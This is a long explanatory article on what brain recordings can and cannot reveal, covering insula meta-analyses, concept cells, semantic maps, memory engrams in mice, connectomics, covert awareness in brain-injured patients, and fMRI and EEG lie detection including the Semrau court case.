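Many claims about the insula come from meta-analyses that, like Neurosynth, spread each published peak over the surrounding area. This can make separate activations appear to overlap. Suppose that pain activates a spot 5 millimetres in radius and a memory task activates another of the same size, with their centres 12 millimetres apart. The two spots don't touch, but if the software marks everything within 10 millimetres of each centre, the marked areas will overlap in a zone up to 8 millimetres thick.

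Kwon, Bo and colleagues avoided this in *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes* (2026) by using the full activity maps of 540 people. The maps came from 36 studies in four categories: pain, appetitive tasks (such as looking at food), aversive tasks that did not involve bodily pain (such as hearing horrible sounds), and cognitive control (such as holding items in memory). Each category included three kinds of task, so a result could not depend on a single type of stimulus.

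For every voxel and category, Kwon and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if there is an effect and if there is none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can give evidence that a region does *not* respond to something. They accepted odds of at least 4.32 to 1 as evidence for or against an effect.

Of 6,012 voxels in the insula, 120 responded to all four categories, and these lay in the upper front part. Another 320, mostly in the middle and towards the back, responded only to pain, while 142 responded only to cognitive control, 75 only to aversive tasks and 14 only to appetitive tasks. Together, these five groups make up about 11% of the insula. The other voxels responded to two or three categories or did not meet the criteria. In data from another 608 people, the zone that had responded to all four categories did so again, and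 each selective zone responded most to its own category.

The study did not examine empathy, but it helps interpret the earlier results. Activity in the upper front part of the insula is poor evidence of shared pain, because that area also responds to food and memory tasks. The middle of the insula is a better candidate. Some voxels there responded to pain but not to the other three categories. Timmers and colleagues found that the area was more active in empathy for pain than in empathy for other negative feelings, and Zhou and colleagues found their common pattern there.

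Kwon and colleagues also compared their zones with maps of brain chemistry. Mu-opioid receptors, the main target of morphine, were relatively common in the general zone and in the zones for pain, appetitive and aversive tasks. A drug that acts on opioid receptors could therefore change both felt pain and empathy without affecting anything specific to pain.

The finer map also has limits. "Pain-selective" means selective compared with three other categories, and the team did not test itching, nausea or breathlessness. To combine the studies, they removed differences in overall insula activity, which hid some of the response to pain at the back of the insula. People's insulas also fold differently, so averaging across people can still blur neighbouring zones.

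### Competing explanations of the overlap

Good evidence still supports the view that felt and observed pain share a code. Zhou and colleagues' pattern could distinguish levels of painful heat, some cingulate neurons respond to both kinds of pain, and the felt-pain signature responds to pictures in people who say they feel others' pain. The strongest further support would be a pattern that was trained on felt pain, tracked the intensity of observed pain in new people, and did not respond to other equally upsetting events. Disrupting the activity behind that pattern should then change both a person's own pain and their judgement of other people's pain, but not their judgement of other people's disgust.

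Others argue that the shared activity reflects general arousal or salience, meaning how strongly an event demands attention. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Corrado Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found a common pattern for felt and observed pain in the left front insula that also represented disgust and unfairness. The general zone on the new insula map fits this view too. The view is harder to reconcile with results from the middle of the insula, where patterns for others' pain could not be used to detect unpleasant pictures. If better-matched controls, such as itching or a sudden threat, produced the same pattern there, the case for a pain code would be much weaker.

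A third possibility is that felt and observed pain have distinct codes in the same region. This would explain why Krishnan and colleagues found overlapping activity but unrelated patterns in the same places. fMRI can't settle the matter, but recordings from many individual neurons could, if they showed that most cells in the region respond to only one kind of pain. Some cingulate neurons respond to both, so the separation isn't complete, but the two populations could still be largely separate.

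Each of these three explanations could be right about a different part of the brain. They also all assume that "empathy for pain" refers to one process, which may be wrong. The analysis that Kranewitter and Schurz updated grouped judging mental states from photographs of eyes with watching others in pain, although the eyes task sounds like a test of understanding. The intermediate group of tasks drew on areas from both of the other groups. "Aversive" may be a similarly loose category. In studies not used for training, Kwon and colleagues could recognise pain from activity in the insula 75% of the time, but aversive tasks only 33% of the time, which was not significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

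If empathy is a family of processes, a pattern that tracks one component should often fail on another, and brain activity should group tasks differently from their psychological labels. Studies have found both, although small samples and differences between laboratories could also explain some of the failures. A single pattern that tracked sharing, understanding and caring across many tasks would be strong evidence against the family view. Neither signature for observed pain is nearly that general, since neither could detect painful pictures in all three data sets Li and colleagues tested.

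## Concepts in single neurons, cortical maps and preserved tissue

Most of the empathy studies used fMRI, which can't show what a single cell responds to. Researchers can record this with electrodes inside the brain. The most famous finding from such recordings is a cell in one patient's hippocampus that fired when the patient saw pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. People often cite it as proof that the brain stores each concept in its own cell.

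### Cells that fire to one person

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight people with drug-resistant epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, and each electrode had fine wires at its tip that could record the activity of single cells. The wires lay in the hippocampus and nearby parts of the medial temporal lobe, a region people need to form new memories.

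In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The team quickly identified which pictures had triggered a response and, in a later session, showed three to eight different views of each of those subjects. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each. Firing counted as a response only if it exceeded the resting average by five standard deviations.

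Of 993 units (single neurons, or small groups that the software couldn't separate), 132 responded to at least one picture. To test whether a unit responded to a person or only to a particular photograph, the researchers measured how well its firing separated all the pictures of that person from the rest, and compared the result with those for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 units passed this test. The Aniston cell fired in response to all seven pictures that showed her by herself, and weakly or not at all to the other 80, including some of her with Brad Pitt.

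Eight units also responded to a written name. One responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to pictures of other people dressed as Catwoman. These share no visual feature. Another recording site responded to both the Sydney Opera House and a Baha'i temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the cells responded to what the patient thought the building was.

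### One picture in a hundred

Cells like these are now called concept cells, but a cell that responds to only one person among about a hundred pictures may also respond to others that weren't shown. Suppose someone can recognise 10,000 people, places and things, and each cell responds to 50 of them. A random set of 100 will include none of a given cell's 50 about 61% of the time, exactly one 30% of the time, and more than one 9% of the time. So about 77% of the cells that respond to anything in the set will respond to only one item in it, even though each would also respond to 49 items outside it.

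The number of responsive cells also suggests that each cell responds to several items. If each cell responded to only one of the 10,000 items, a set of 94 pictures would include the right one for less than 1% of cells. Quian Quiroga and colleagues got responses from 13% of their units. The comparison is loose, because they favoured familiar subjects and the 13% comes from later sessions with pictures that had already produced responses. They also argued that finding an effective picture in half an hour suggests that each cell has several. Eight of their 51 units responded to two different people or things.

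According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Jennifer Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a cell that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and less strongly to Whoopi Goldberg.

In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) think the pairings reflect personal associations. If you meet two people at the same party, a cell that responded to one may start responding to the other. Other researchers propose that some of these cells are "feature neurons", which respond to faces that look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study behind this proposal showed each picture only once and accepted responses just two standard deviations above baseline. They add that the cells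 in that study fired after about 438 milliseconds, which is late for visual perception. They cite a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both fought Sylvester Stallone in *Rocky* films, but not to Stallone. The two men look little alike, but one cell isn't enough to settle the question, and Quian Quiroga has a stake in the answer.

### Local, sparse and distributed codes

A "grandmother cell", an idea from the 1960s, would respond to your grandmother and to nothing else. A brain built from such cells would use a local code, in which each unit stands for one thing. In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. A sparse code is a distributed code in which only a few units are active at a time. The difference in capacity is large even with ten units that can only be on or off:

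| Code | Units on at once | Things the ten units can represent | Things each unit responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Sparse | 2 | 45 | 9 |
| Distributed, any pattern allowed | 0 to 10 | 1,024 | 512 |

The extra capacity can make combinations ambiguous. Suppose that in the sparse code units 1 and 2 together mean "dog", and units 3 and 4 mean "ball". Seeing a dog with a ball turns on all four, but so would seeing the two things represented by units 1 and 3 and by units 2 and 4. A local code avoids this confusion but is more fragile, because losing one unit erases one thing completely. In the fully distributed code, losing a unit groups the 1,024 patterns into 512 pairs, and the two patterns in each pair can no longer be told apart, though neither is erased completely.

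Concept cells seem to use a sparse code. The responsive units in the 2005 study reacted to an average of 2.8% of the pictures, far fewer than would be expected from a dense code. Grandmother cells, which respond to only one person or thing, could have produced a similar figure, because each person or thing appeared in several pictures. But some units responded to two different people or things, which is better evidence against grandmother cells.

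### Neurons and the meaning of words

Newer studies have used speech instead of pictures. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 people who were awake during brain surgery and who each heard about 130 sentences. The team used word embeddings to sort the words into nine categories, such as food, animals, actions and family, and found that 48 neurons responded differently to at least one category. Of these, 19 came from the larger of two groups of participants, and 16 of those 19 preferred a single category.

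This preference was partial, averaging 0.32 on a scale from 0 (equal responses to all categories) to 1 (a response to only one). A decoder that combined the 48 neurons picked the right category for 36% of words, compared with 11% by guessing. That is good evidence that a small patch of cortex carries information about meaning, but the decoder identified only a word's category, such as food, and not the word itself.

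Selectivity depended strongly on context, falling from 0.34 to 0.19 when participants heard the same words in random order. Decoding was 26% accurate for the words easiest to predict from the sentence so far and 10% accurate, no better than guessing, for the most surprising ones. The decoder may therefore have picked up some of the listener's expectations, since a listener can anticipate a food word in a sentence about a picnic before hearing it. Sound alone can't explain the results, because neurons distinguished "sun" from "son" more sharply than they distinguished different-sounding words from the same category.

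Many of the original concept cells were found in the hippocampus, but in one study of speech, typical neurons there responded to several unrelated words. The study, *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026), recorded 498 neurons in 15 people as they listened to 47 minutes of stories. When the researchers grouped the responses into 13 components, the top words were close in meaning in only one. In eight they were as varied in meaning as randomly chosen words, and in four they were even more varied.

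That looks like a distributed code, and Yan and Hayden argue that both findings can be right. Concept-cell experiments show participants a few isolated pictures, which favours cells with one clear preference, whereas a story presents thousands of words in quick succession. Their evidence for the contrast is partly indirect. They compared the neurons with simulated concept cells, and they mapped each neuron's preferences from a model's predictions of its responses to 50,000 nouns, most of which no participant heard.

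Findings also conflict on whether context changes what a hippocampal neuron responds to. Yan and Hayden report that neurons' preferences shifted from story to story in all 15 people. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, patients learned two stories about the same person or place, and 97% of the responsive neurons fired the same way in both. The researchers could decode who a story was about but not which story it was.

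Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found that separate cells can represent the context. Their 16 patients compared pairs of pictures after a question such as "Bigger?" or "Older?". Of 3,109 neurons, 597 responded to particular pictures, and 524 of those were unaffected by the question. Another 127 responded to the question but not to particular pictures. Only 50 responded to specific combinations, such as a train when the question was about brightness. These results may not conflict, because the tasks differ so much. People can recognize a face on a screen without context, but they need the rest of a story to know what "bank" means in it.

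If single cells are this changeable, stable meaning may lie in how patterns of activity across cells relate to each other. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* reports on four people who spoke both English and Spanish. Most of their hippocampal neurons responded differently in the two languages, but the patterns for "cat" and "dog" were related in much the same way in both. A few cells responded similarly to translations such as "earth" and "tierra", but excluding them from the analysis did not change the result.

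Neurons also carry information about words a person is about to say. NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026) reports that recordings from eight people in free conversation predicted the meaning and grammatical role of upcoming words. Mass General Research Institute's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech* (2026) adds that the signals appeared up to a second before the word, and that the neurons were widely spread, with the strongest responses on the left. Some processing of heard words may not require awareness, since Katlowitz (2025) found that hippocampal neurons still processed word meanings in patients under general anaesthesia.

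### A map of meaning across the cortex

Electrodes sample a few hundred cells in places that surgeons chose for medical reasons. To see how meaning is laid out across the whole cortex, Alexander Huth and colleagues used fMRI in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex* (2016). Seven people listened to about two hours of stories. The team described each word by how often it occurs near each word on a list of common words, then fitted an encoding model for every voxel. The weights show which kinds of word raise a voxel's activity. If words that often occur near "mother" raise it and words that often occur near "metre" don't, the voxel probably responds more to family than to measurement.

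*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) summarises the result as showing that the brain represented the content of the stories in maps organised by meaning. Related words activated the same patches, but words from one domain activated several patches, often far apart. *Detection of Brain Network Communities During Natural Speech Comprehension* cites the map as evidence that both hemispheres take part in following ordinary speech, although studies of single words had led researchers to expect mainly the left to respond. *Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations* (2025) split meaning into finer components and found that these were also spread over networks of regions.

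So no single patch on the map is the place for "mother". The map doesn't show what each patch contributes, just as the Texas decoder's ability to recover a story's gist from different regions doesn't show what each region contributes.

fMRI also needs neighbouring neurons to have something in common. In the medial temporal lobe they usually respond to unrelated things, as Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out, so the preferences average out and concept cells are invisible to a scanner. Even electrodes on the brain's surface can miss what nearby cells are doing. In *Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus*, small groups of neurons in the temporal lobe carried information about both speech sounds and word meanings, although the nearest surface electrodes showed no detectable change in signal power. A blank area on a map may only mean that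 the sensor was too coarse.

### A mouse's decision, decoded almost everywhere

In mice, researchers can record individual neurons across most of the brain. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* reports that the International Brain Laboratory, a research collaboration, did this in 139 mice and 279 brain areas, using recordings from 12 laboratories. All the mice did the same task, which *Decoding decision-making behavior from sparse neural spiking activity* describes. A pattern appears on one side of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to centre it. The mouse gets water for a correct turn and hears a burst of noise after a mistake.

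Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, found signs of the mouse's movement almost everywhere they recorded, and widespread responses to the reward. Fewer regions let them decode which side the visual pattern was on. That signal appeared first in the visual areas and later in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, similarly decoded the movements of licking mice from more than 20 regions.

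If a choice can be decoded from nearly every region, decoding it from one region is weak evidence of where the mouse made it. A turn of the wheel moves the paws, changes what the mouse sees and feels, and brings water. A decoder could therefore identify the choice from a region that only registers touch. The claim that a choice can be decoded from a region is the weakest of the three claims about location in the first section, and it holds for most of the brain.

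A region where the choice becomes decodable only after the wheel has moved can't have caused the turn. A region with an earlier signal is a more likely cause, but that signal could be a copy sent from elsewhere, and only an intervention can show whether the choice depends on it. The decision may also have no single location if several regions reach it together by exchanging signals.

### Switching on the cells of one memory

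The findings so far relied on recordings of active neurons. A preserved brain has cells, connections and molecules but no activity. Researchers have tested whether a memory leaves a physical trace in particular cells by tagging those cells and reactivating them.

Xu Liu and colleagues did this in 2012. *How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory* explains the method, which uses mice with an altered gene:

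1. When a neuron is very active, it switches on a gene called c-fos. In these mice, that also produces a protein that can switch on an added gene.
2. The added gene makes channelrhodopsin, a light-sensitive channel. Blue light then makes the neuron fire.
3. The drug doxycycline, mixed into the food, blocks the added gene. Taking the drug away opens a period in which active cells tag themselves.

During that period, the mice received foot shocks in a particular box. Later, in a different box where nothing bad had happened, shining blue light on the tagged cells in the dentate gyrus (part of the hippocampus) made the mice freeze, a sign of fear. *Dietary polyphenols enhance optogenetic recall of fear memory* describes a repeat of the experiment with two controls. Light caused hardly any freezing before the shocks, and it had no effect in mice whose cells carried only a fluorescent marker.

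Activating these cells is therefore enough to bring back the fear. They also seem to be needed for normal recall, since the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* lists an experiment in which silencing them reduced freezing. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes how the same technique can create a false memory. The researchers tagged the cells that were active in a harmless box, then reactivated them while shocking the mouse elsewhere. The mouse later feared the harmless box.

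These findings don't show that the tagged cells hold the whole memory. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* suggests that the tagged cells may work by activating cells in the amygdala that link the box to the shock. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* reports cells for the same memory in several regions. It also notes that 20 pulses per second work well in the dentate gyrus, while other areas respond better to four. A region can therefore seem to have no part in a memory because the researchers used the wrong pulse rate.

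A memory trace can remain in the brain after the memory can no longer be recalled. Mice, like people, forget their infancy. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers tagged cells when mice were shocked at 17 days old. At 63 days, shining light on those cells brought the fear back. Mice that had been in the same box without shocks had just as many tagged cells but did not freeze, so counting tagged cells under a microscope could not have distinguished the two groups.

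### A cubic millimetre of wiring

Electron microscopes can show much more than a tag. The MICrONS project mapped the wiring of a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain, and Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) present it in full in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. According to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, researchers first recorded more than 70,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then sliced and imaged the same tissue and reconstructed about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses.

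Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used activity and wiring data from the same cells to test how the two are related. Neurons that respond to similar visual features are more likely to connect, even after accounting for how close their branches run. This holds within and between areas of the visual cortex.

So wiring does contain information about function, but only as a statistical tendency between pairs of cells. If one cell is known to prefer vertical edges, a cell connected to it is somewhat more likely to prefer them too. Without recordings, the wiring could suggest that two cells have similar preferences, but not what those preferences are. The MICrONS team knew the preferences because they had recorded the living mouse. Visual cortex is also a favourable case because its inputs come from the eye in an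 orderly way. Nothing comparable is known for the hippocampal cells that respond to a mixture of unrelated words.

### Finding a known memory and reading an unknown one

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists how the brain stores long-term memories. About 70% agreed that it stores them mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, but the respondents reached no consensus on which structural details matter. Their median estimate of the probability that any long-term memory could be extracted from a static snapshot of brain structure was around 40%.

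This survey covers opinions about what is possible in principle, and a wide range of answers is defensible. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) judged in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* that most studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence was still missing. If part of a memory depends on molecules inside the cell, a wiring diagram would leave that part out.

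The tagging experiments triggered memories without reading them, though they are sometimes cited as a step towards reading them. The researchers created the memory, knew when it formed and marked whichever cells were active at the time. They could then trigger it without understanding the code, much as someone can press "play" without knowing how a recording stores sound. They could tell from the mouse's freezing that it was afraid, but not what it remembered about the box.

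To read an unknown memory from preserved tissue, a researcher would have to work out which cells and synapses belong together, with no tag to mark them, and what each pattern stands for. Every decoder described so far learned what patterns stand for from recordings of living brains, made while researchers knew what the person was seeing, hearing or trying to say. Even decoders that transfer between people usually need the new person to watch some films first, which a preserved brain can't do. A preserved Jennifer Aniston cell would also have no label, because researchers found out what it responded to by showing the patient pictures.

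The missing examples might come from other brains, if researchers learned general rules for inferring content from structure through enough projects like MICrONS. In a fair but modest first test, researchers would train some mice to fear one box and others to fear another, preserve their brains, and ask a second team to identify from structure alone which box each mouse had feared.

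## Tests on people who cannot or will not answer

A researcher trying to read a preserved brain would have no known answers to learn from. Doctors and police face a milder version of this problem with living people. Some patients with severe brain injuries can't speak or move, so they can't tell anyone whether they are aware, and some suspects can speak but have good reasons to lie. Brain recordings have been much more useful with these patients than with suspects.

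### Imagining tennis

Doctors normally judge awareness from behaviour, such as whether a patient looks at a named object or squeezes a hand on request. *Consensus on covert awareness* reports that without sensitive assessment tools, the diagnosis can be wrong in nearly 40% of cases. One reason is that a patient may understand the request but be unable to move.

In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues described a young woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, meaning she was awake but showed no sign of awareness. While she lay in an fMRI scanner, they asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds at a time, and at other times to imagine walking through her house. Imagining tennis activated the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements. Imagining the house activated three other areas, including one that people use when finding their way around. Her activity in all four was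 statistically indistinguishable from that of 12 healthy volunteers.

Critics objected that hearing the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the activity without awareness. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that automatic responses to words last a few seconds and occur in areas that process words. The woman's responses lasted the full 30 seconds, until she heard the cue to rest. The team also scanned a volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity. A single volunteer is a weak control, but the duration of the woman's responses is hard to explain as an automatic reaction to words.

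The timing makes this inference much safer than most reverse inferences. The supplementary motor area can be active for many reasons, but few of them would switch it on and off at a researcher's command. To produce that pattern, a patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and keep following it for half a minute. Doctors already accept squeezing a hand on request as a sign of awareness, although a sceptic could say of either test that the patient might pass it without experiencing anything.

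Martin Monti and colleagues tried the method on 54 patients in 2010. Five could do the task, including two who had been diagnosed as vegetative. One patient then used it to answer questions about his life, imagining tennis for one answer and the house for the other. The researchers had chosen questions with answers they could check, such as his father's name. He got five out of six right, and on the sixth the scan showed almost no activity. By guessing, he would have got the first five right about 3% of the time.

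### One patient in four

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined results from 353 adults at six centres. Researchers had examined them at the bedside and given them tasks, such as imagining tennis or opening and closing a hand, during fMRI, EEG or both. The table shows how many responded to the commands in at least one of these tests.

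| Tests given | Patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside | Patients who did respond at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| All patients | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

A quarter of the patients who seemed unable to follow commands could follow them when tested in a scanner or with EEG. These patients were typically younger than the others and more likely to have had a head injury. The 25% figure isn't a good estimate for all such patients, because the centres recruited people in different ways and used different tasks, and their detection rates ranged from 2% to 45%. Some families had also enrolled patients who had already survived for months or years.

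A negative result means little, because the brain tests missed 62% of the patients in the right-hand column, all of whom had followed a command or spoken intelligibly at the bedside. Imagining an action for minutes may take more memory and concentration than responding to a single request, and many patients drift in and out of alertness. The analyses are also strict, to avoid false positives. Even among healthy volunteers, the centres' methods had detected a response in only 70–100%.

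Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of being aware, and the test detects 38% of aware patients and wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of unaware ones. A positive result then raises the probability of awareness to 88%, while a negative result lowers it only to about 40%.

### Positive results without a command

Many of the analyses are designed to achieve the 5% in that example, but some don't. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms* (November 2026), Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues ran ten published EEG analyses on recordings from patients who had received no commands, so any positive result was false. Seven of the analyses gave positive results for 0–7% of patients, but the other three did so for 14%, 22% and 23%. These three also gave positive results for 12–27% of people in a coma a day after cardiac arrest.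 *Covert Consciousness* (2025) had proposed this kind of check, but nobody seems to have run it across the published methods before.

If the false positive rate in the example were 23%, a positive result would raise the probability of awareness from 50% to only 62%. Retesting increases the chance of at least one false positive. With one of the analyses, the share of patients with at least one positive result grew from 14% after one run to 63% after seven.

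Bodien and colleagues cite the 2011 method with the 23% rate among the methods for their EEG work, so some of their EEG results may be false positives. That can't explain the responses of patients who had only fMRI. Of those 61 patients, 11 responded, whereas a 5% error rate would produce about three responses by chance. But fMRI and EEG agreed hardly better than chance on which patients could follow commands. Fluctuating alertness or errors in either test could explain this.

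Gorenshtein and colleagues traced the fault in the 2011 method to treating several measurements from the same command as independent evidence. The corrected method gave positive results for only 0.8% of new patients who were given no commands, and it still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining movements and resting. In another group of stroke patients, it was poor at telling left-hand from right-hand imagery. This matters more for communication than for detecting awareness, because a patient answering yes or no needs two mental tasks that the analysis can tell apart.

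The team had to rebuild most of the analyses from published descriptions, and a second attempt to rebuild two of them gave quite different results. So the percentages may not apply to the software that hospitals use. Any hospital can check this by running its own analysis on recordings made without commands.

### A scan for lies

fMRI lie detection relies on the idea that lying takes more effort than telling the truth, because the liar has to hold back one answer and produce another. Researchers look for areas that are more active during lies. According to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, most studies found such areas in the prefrontal cortex, but even studies with similar procedures didn't fully replicate one another. These were also averages over groups, while a court wants to know about one person.

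The best-known attempt to use such a test in court involved Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in American nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of fraudulently billing public health insurance. In 2009 his lawyer approached Steven Laken, the head of the company Cephos, who tested Semrau for free. Judge Jane Stranch (2012) writes in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* that questions about billing appeared on a screen above Semrau's head, along with an instruction to lie or to tell the truth.

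Suppose the question is "Did you bill this code to cheat Medicare?" A man who didn't intend to cheat says no when told to tell the truth and yes when told to lie, and his brain should be more active when he says yes. If he did intend to cheat, his supposedly truthful no is a lie, so the difference should shrink or reverse. Unrelated questions, such as "Is today Tuesday?", provided a baseline.

Laken reported accuracies of 86–97% from laboratory studies, in which volunteers typically pretended to steal a ring or a watch and could earn a little money by lying successfully. When volunteers carried out a mock act of sabotage, accuracy fell to 71%. Giorgio Ganis, who studies these tests, told Inverse that laboratory accuracy was in the high 80s, and that fMRI wasn't reliably better at detecting lies than measuring sweat on the skin (*2 Simple Mental Tricks Helped Liars Beat a Brain-Scanning Lie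 Detector Test*).

Semrau's first scan, about the main billing charges, indicated he was "not deceptive", but the second, about a different kind of bill, indicated he was deceptive. He had complained of being tired, so Laken repeated the second test on another day, and Semrau passed. To explain the failed test, Laken said the method had "a huge false positive problem" and that in one study only 6% of truthful people had passed.

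This explanation makes Semrau's two passes unlikely. If he was telling the truth throughout and had a 6% chance of passing each scan, he would have passed at least two out of three only about 1% of the time. Repeating a test until someone passes also helps liars. A liar with a 14% chance of passing one scan has a 36% chance of passing at least one out of three, if the results are independent.

### Why the court excluded it

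The trial court refused to let the jury hear about the scans, and in 2012 a federal appeals court upheld that decision. American rules of evidence require an expert's methods to be reliable. The court accepted that researchers had tested fMRI lie detection in laboratories and published the results, but nobody knew its error rate in real cases. Volunteers who pretend to steal a watch don't risk prison and haven't lived with the lie for years. Semrau was also 63, while the studies had tested people aged 18 to 50, and none of the studies had used a best-of-three design.

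The error rate may be impossible to measure properly. In a laboratory, the researcher knows who took the watch, but only Semrau knew what he had intended when he sent the bills, so nobody could check the result of his scan.

The court also found that the evidence was more likely to mislead the jury than to help it. Prosecutors hadn't known about the test, so Semrau had risked nothing by taking it. The results covered his answers only as a whole, and Laken admitted that Semrau could have lied on some of the most important questions and still passed. The jury had convicted him on three counts of fraud and acquitted him on nearly all the others, which is compatible with a finding that he was truthful overall.

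Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reproduces a passage in which the judges did not rule out accepting better technology. They quoted Laken as saying, "I would subject myself to this over a jury any day."

### How to beat the test

A suspect can also interfere with the scan, as Ganis and colleagues showed in *Lying in the scanner* (2011). Volunteers saw a series of dates, including their own birthday, and denied that any was special. The researchers could identify the birthday from brain activity in every case. They then taught people to move a finger or toe imperceptibly whenever certain other dates appeared. This made those dates important too, so the birthday no longer stood out, and accuracy fell to 33%.

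Purely mental tricks also work, and an examiner can't see them. Inverse describes a later experiment in which people recalled personal memories when they saw irrelevant items and focused on superficial features of the items they were hiding. Accuracy dropped by 20%. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* points out that a suspect could also do sums during the baseline questions, which would make the baseline look as effortful as a lie. It also raises the possibility that a well-rehearsed story takes almost no effort to tell. In that case, the scanner would have nothing to detect even without a trick.

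Decoding memories directly has the same problem. In some fMRI studies, decoders can identify whether a person has seen a face before with 70–90% accuracy. Uncapher (2015) asked participants to hide their recognition by concentrating on something else when they saw a familiar face and calling up a memory when they saw a new one. The decoder performed much worse, sometimes getting the answers the wrong way round. Volunteers in the Texas story experiments resisted their decoders in a similar way, by silently naming animals.

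### EEG tests for guilty knowledge

Police have mainly used EEG when recording brain activity. A concealed information test measures whether someone recognises details of a crime, not whether they are lying. The examiner shows a detail that only the culprit and the police should know, such as the murder weapon, among similar but unrelated items. When people recognise something significant in a series, their EEG typically shows a positive wave called the P300, which begins about 300 milliseconds after the item appears. A larger wave for the real weapon than for the other items suggests that the person recognises it.

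This is a better design than lie detection because the results can be compared with chance. If a list contains five knives and the suspect knows nothing about the crime, the real one has a one in five chance of producing the largest response. With five such lists about different details, an innocent person has a one in 3,125 chance of responding most to the right item every time. That holds only if the police have kept the details secret and the real weapon doesn't stand out for some other reason. A witness, a newspaper reader or a suspect who saw the weapon during an earlier interview might recognise it.

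Like fMRI, the test is vulnerable to deliberate tricks. Suppose the real weapon produces a wave of 10 microvolts and the other knives produce 4. If the suspect raises the waves for the other knives to 8 by wiggling a toe at each one, the gap shrinks from 6 microvolts to 2. *The effect of mental countermeasures* describes a newer procedure, the complex trial protocol, which separates recognising an item from the person's other task. It has resisted several kinds of trick. In *Countering Countermeasures*, Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014) present items so quickly that people barely notice the irrelevant ones and have little chance to react to them on purpose. Both improvements are promising, but volunteers in an experiment have less reason than a suspect to practise countermeasures.

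According to *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* ("Tech giants want to harvest your brain"), a 2026 article on the Chinese site Huxiu, police in Dubai have used an EEG system called iCognative for several years. In one reported case, a murder suspect's brainwaves spiked when he saw a picture of the weapon, and he confessed as soon as he was confronted with the result. The confession is poor evidence that the test works. Someone who believes a machine has caught him may confess even if the machine is useless, and an innocent person might confess under the same pressure. Judging the system would require knowing how often it gives positive results for innocent people.

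In 2008 a court in Pune, India, convicted a woman of murder partly on the basis of an EEG test. Two years later, in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka*, India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing anyone to take such a test violates the right against self-incrimination. Suspects can still agree to a test. The result isn't admissible, but the police can use any evidence it leads them to.

### Patients and suspects compared

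The two uses differ mainly in whether the person cooperates. A patient who wants to be noticed will try to produce the clearest signal possible. A patient who doesn't try gets a negative result, which proves little in any case. A suspect may try to spoil the signal, which makes both positive and negative results harder to trust.

Researchers also have more to check their results against when they test a patient than when they test for lies. They can't observe awareness directly, but they choose the commands and know exactly when the activity should start and stop. For communication, they can calibrate the test for that patient with questions whose answers the family knows before anyone asks about pain or treatment. An examiner can calibrate a lie detector on trivial lies, such as a false answer about the day of the week, but there is little reason to expect a lie about a crime years ago to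 produce the same response.

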